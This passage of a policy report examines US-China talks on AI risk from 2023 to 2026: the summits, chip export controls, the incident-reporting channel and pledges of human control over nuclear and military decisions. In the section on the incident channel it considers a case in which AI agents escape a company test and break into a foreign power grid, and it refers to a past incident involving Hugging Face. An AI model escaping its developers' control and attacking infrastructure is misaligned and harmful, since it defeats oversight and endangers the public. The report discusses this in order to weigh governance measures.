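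The gap between signing and joining a treaty is realistic. President Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Metaculus would count a treaty that only monitored AI development as a success, so the chance of one that stopped superintelligence must be lower than these figures. Even a treaty of the weaker kind had only a 25% chance of binding both countries by 2035, which is near the late end of the AI Futures Project's range for the arrival of superintelligence.

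Foreign policy experts are also pessimistic. In its survey *AI and the Next Global Order*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 of them how governments would manage advanced AI by 2035. CFR reports that more than 80% expected the rules to be fragmented. The experts picked an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely source of a binding framework. But CFR asked who would be behind such a framework if one emerged, so the answers don't show how likely the experts thought that was.

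CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that more than 70% of these experts thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% expected it to make little difference. A small group on Metaculus gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient in a far worse case, in which AI kills more than a million people before 2050. Both groups could be right, since governments might work together better after a disaster and still do too little to prevent the next one.

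### From opinion to action

Public support may do little to get a treaty signed, as the proposed ban on autonomous weapons shows. Majorities of both parties supported a treaty banning them in the Maryland survey, yet Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition* (2021) gives only a 5% chance that the United States will sign one before 2031. Voters rarely choose a president because of a weapons treaty, and the armed forces have strong views about the weapons they want.

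Public opinion had a stronger movement behind it in the early 1980s. Polls usually found that at least 70% of Americans wanted the superpowers to freeze their nuclear arsenals, up to a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year. Reagan opposed the freeze, then won 49 of the 50 states in 1984 against a candidate who supported it. Some historians think the movement nevertheless helped push him towards negotiations. If so, it did this by making him want to look like a peacemaker, and he still needed a Soviet leader who would make concessions.

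Support for slowing AI has not yet become an obvious electoral threat to politicians. Trump opposes a slowdown, and 67% of adults told AP-NORC that they disapproved of his handling of AI. But few thought either party would handle it better, so dissatisfied voters had no obvious alternative. This could change if one party made a limit on superintelligence its policy, or if Congress held a vote that put every member's position on record. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, which gives ambitious politicians a reason to pursue such a policy or vote.

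Even then, voters would have more influence over domestic rules than over a deal with China. Congress can pass safety standards but cannot make a president negotiate a treaty. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so candidates for the 2028 presidential election have more reason than he does to care about these polls. If they promise to seek an agreement, voters could judge the winner on whether serious talks follow.

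## What leaders have agreed on AI since 2023

The presidents of the United States and China discussed the risks of AI at five summits between November 2023 and November 2026. They agreed to hold talks, to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, and to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. They announced no limit on how powerful an AI system may become.

Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. Both governments published the agreement on an incident channel. Others appear only in a readout, one government's own summary of a meeting. The most recent come from remarks to journalists by Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. A government can back away from a spoken remark more easily than from a text it has published.

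### Talks under Biden

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, near San Francisco. The White House said their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. The two presidents also restored contacts between their armed forces, which China had cut in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A month before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China.

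Officials held the promised talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to the chip restrictions. On the same day, the White House announced it would double the tariff on Chinese semiconductors.

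The Americans had come to Geneva to discuss AI's dangers. According to Geopolitechs, China valued the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with the United States, which would explain why it put foreign policy officials in charge. Diplomats trying to repair a relationship will naturally raise whatever is damaging it most, which for China was the chip restrictions.

The Geneva talks may still have led to one agreement. When Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, the White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with producing this agreement. It is the clearest commitment the two countries have made on AI, because it concerns one kind of weapon and one decision. It also required little of either government,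 since neither had shown any wish to let a computer start a nuclear war. It does not rule out AI in the systems that detect an attack or advise a president. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines.

About two weeks after the Lima meeting, the United States restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in electronics and weapons.

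The second round of talks never took place. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that it did not reach the agenda after Trump returned to office in January 2025, and that the two governments went two years without formally discussing AI risks. The Trump administration had little interest in the subject and argued with China about chips instead.

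### The restart in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but said they were hard to propose while the two countries were competing.

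Bessent said the two countries would use the talks to set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Like the Security Council's resolution on terrorist finance after 9/11, the protocol would restrict groups that both governments already want to stop, not either country's own developers. Before the summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested something broader, saying the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

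The United States slightly loosened its chip restrictions during the visit. Fudan University cites a Reuters report that American officials had let about ten Chinese companies buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in all. The H200 is a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best. The sales came with conditions: the American government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Nvidia had delivered none by late May, and in November Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders". An American president who hoped to trade chips for Chinese restraint would therefore have to offer better ones or drop the conditions.

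Bessent had expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks. On 24 September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, so the talks seem to have taken about four months to begin.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. The next morning Trump said AI would be a big topic, but he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the White House that day, Xi urged him to agree on safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump's description of China's position could still be roughly right if Xi wanted only safeguards that would not slow Chinese developers. There is little other public evidence about whether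 Xi would accept a slowdown, but the attack on Amodei's plan in the Global Times suggests he would not, at least while American chip controls remained in place.

Officials had prepared more than Trump's remark implied. Bessent had spent much of the pre-summit talks on an alert system for AI incidents. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", its name for AI in general. The Chinese foreign ministry described both measures in almost the same terms but called the technology AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

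The two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

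### A speech and a chip rule

On 10 November Bessent told guests at a dinner in New York what he expected from the next summit, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. He also warned the guests to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. Such an exchange would be close to what Singer and the Brookings researchers had proposed.

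Five days later the American government closed a large gap in its chip controls. The old rules restricted shipments of chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries, such as Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented computing could make up a quarter of China's total AI computing by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

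Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company access to more than a certain amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. That equals about 760 H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each. At the rate used earlier for data centres, that many chips would reach the MIRI draft's training limit in under six weeks. Suppliers must also keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' identities.

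The Commerce Department released the rule, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from its Bureau of Industry and Security, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent's own department was therefore preparing new restrictions on China while he spoke about cooperation. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads the unusual wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had favoured selling chips to China.

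The government scheduled the rule to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Restricting chips while discussing safety makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead and avoid accidents, roughly as Amodei recommends. But Chinese officials can reasonably suspect that the talks are meant to make them accept second place.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

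Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" and added that "we have to be careful". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts these remarks with the Chinese ministry's account of his meeting with Xi, in which Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The ministry did not describe any safety mechanism the two leaders had agreed on.

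A day later, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

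Bessent was also vague about what the agreement covers. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target fits the first description but perhaps not the second. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure may accept whatever a machine recommends.

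Even a precise version would do little to reduce the risk from superintelligence. A rule that an officer must approve every attack would make it harder for AI to start a war by mistake but would not stop a company from losing control of a model during testing.

Trump went further than Bessent that same Friday. He told reporters that the trouble with superintelligence (SI) was that "it may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Eight weeks earlier he had said he did not expect any guardrails. He did not explain what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. At the same press conference he said that "whoever wins SI wins" and that he would be willing to sell China no chips at all.

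The table compares the two governments' accounts of each round of talks since 2024, apart from the statement on nuclear weapons.

| Talks | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | "Constructive" talks; objections to chip controls | "Constructive" talks; concern about misuse, including by China |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new dialogue on AI | No formal announcement at first; in interviews, a protocol to keep models from non-state actors |
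| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | The same two measures, and an agreement to say "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | More cooperation on AI; Xi's call for human control | In spoken remarks, humans involved in military decisions, and joint guardrails |

The American and Chinese accounts match most closely for the Washington meeting, where officials had worked on the measures beforehand, and least closely for Shenzhen, where the American claims were the most ambitious. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described even though only the American side has reported it, since he has often spoken of human control and has no obvious reason to object. But if a Chinese general ignored the agreement, the United States could not point to any published Chinese promise.

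### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the most concrete result of 2026. It would be most useful in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, for example if AI agents escaped from a test at an American company and broke into a Chinese power grid.

American officials would have to decide whether this was an event they should report. The published terms don't define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would count. The United States had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but two rivals may disagree about which incidents those are.

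They would then need to know whom to call, but the terms name no office or official on either side. Someone would also have to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The leaders would have to authorise staff on both sides to talk even when relations were at their worst.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each government would have to tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union made a firm promise in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. A similar promise about AI would be harder to keep because governments depend on companies to find out what has happened. In the Hugging Face case, that apparently took OpenAI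 about a week. An American president could not warn Xi in time unless companies monitored their agents closely and had to report trouble within hours.

Finally, a government that receives an alert has to be able to act on it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who calls the channel a step in the right direction, points out that neither government would have a clear way to convince the other that an incident was not a deliberate attack. An American official could say that the agents had escaped by accident, but a spy agency that had released them on purpose would say the same. The developer's records might show which was true, but they might also reveal how its models work. A useful procedure would specify in advance who could see those records and how quickly the company had to shut its agents down.

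Before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua University, proposed joint exercises on AI risks and a channel for communicating about incidents. The governments have since agreed to the channel. Joint exercises would help them find its flaws before a real incident. Like the 1963 hotline, which limited no weapons, the channel can be useful despite its modest scope. But it can only help leaders manage an accident, and the worst accident with superintelligence might be impossible to manage.

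### Two countries or the whole world

Other governments have also discussed AI, at a series of summits that have put less and less emphasis on extreme risks. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety promises. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. India named the February 2026 summit in New Delhi the "AI Impact Summit", and much of it concerned AI's benefits for development.

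Concern about extreme risks returned at the United Nations in September 2026, after the summer's incidents. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

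China's official position is the opposite of Trump's: it wants the United Nations to play the central role. In July 2026, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. This makes China look more cooperative, but it is easy to support a UN process that the United States is certain to block. Scholars close to the debate in Beijing also dislike the idea of a private deal between two powers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says that AI governance must not become a closed club and must include poorer countries.

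Trump's and Xi's positions overlap only where Trump will make a bilateral arrangement and Xi doesn't insist on including other countries. That is enough for an incident channel. But a ban on superintelligence would eventually have to bind other countries, and Trump has ruled out the kind of organisation that most proposals would use to bind them.

### Would talks help the rival?

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump can approve talks because he is confident the United States is ahead. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said summits were unlikely to change relations much and that the United States had not altered its basic choice to compete, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

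Some American politicians think even talking to China about AI is dangerous. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor that China might not be a trustworthy partner and that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them, so the disagreement does not follow party lines. Blumenthal's worry is partly justified when experts compare how they test models, because a good test can reveal what a model can do and how its developers control it. The worry applies much less to a line for reporting accidents, which would not normally require either country to share its methods.

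China has a similar fear. Bessent has said the United States would build American values into its AI standards and then spread them around the world. Cai warns that China would refuse to be "folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone. Both countries might therefore want to learn about each other's safety work but avoid anything that looks like accepting the other's supervision.

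### Measuring the record

Trump and Xi both now say that AI needs some control, but neither has clearly said that superintelligence might escape it. Bessent emphasises the dangers of terrorists, misunderstandings and autonomous weapons. Xi's phrase "under human control" comes closer, although a leader could use it about generals or chatbots. Chinese officials have at least had access to the stronger argument, since a leading foreign policy institute in Beijing warned in May 2026 that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. When the American government met AI companies in early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) still described Trump as not sharing the fear that AI might destroy humanity.

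Neither leader has put reducing the danger from AI ahead of competing with the other country. The United States has tightened its chip controls around the time of most of the meetings, and China has responded by restricting mineral exports. The 2026 talks continued despite this, an improvement on 2024, partly because neither government has had to give up any chips, training runs or weapons.

The two countries have agreed to exchange views, send alerts and involve people in some military decisions. None of these commitments requires inspectors or would delay superintelligence. The proposals for a halt would also begin with confidence-building, so the record is as consistent with the early stage of a serious agreement as it is with two governments trying to look responsible while they race.

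The record is least encouraging about whether an agreement would last. The Geneva dialogue ended when the United States changed presidents, and its replacement depends even more on Trump and Xi personally. Bessent said in his November speech that the two men's relationship now defines relations between their countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office, and from January 2027 the new Congress may press him to tighten the chip controls.

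Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that the United States had removed much of the substance from the summit's agenda, leaving it largely as a setting for the two leaders. American officials have also asked the G20 not to govern AI. That leaves the two presidents free to put their joint AI guardrails in writing, but they have no deadline for doing so. Ng (2026) explains in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they also have to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what to do about a trade truce that expires on 10 January.
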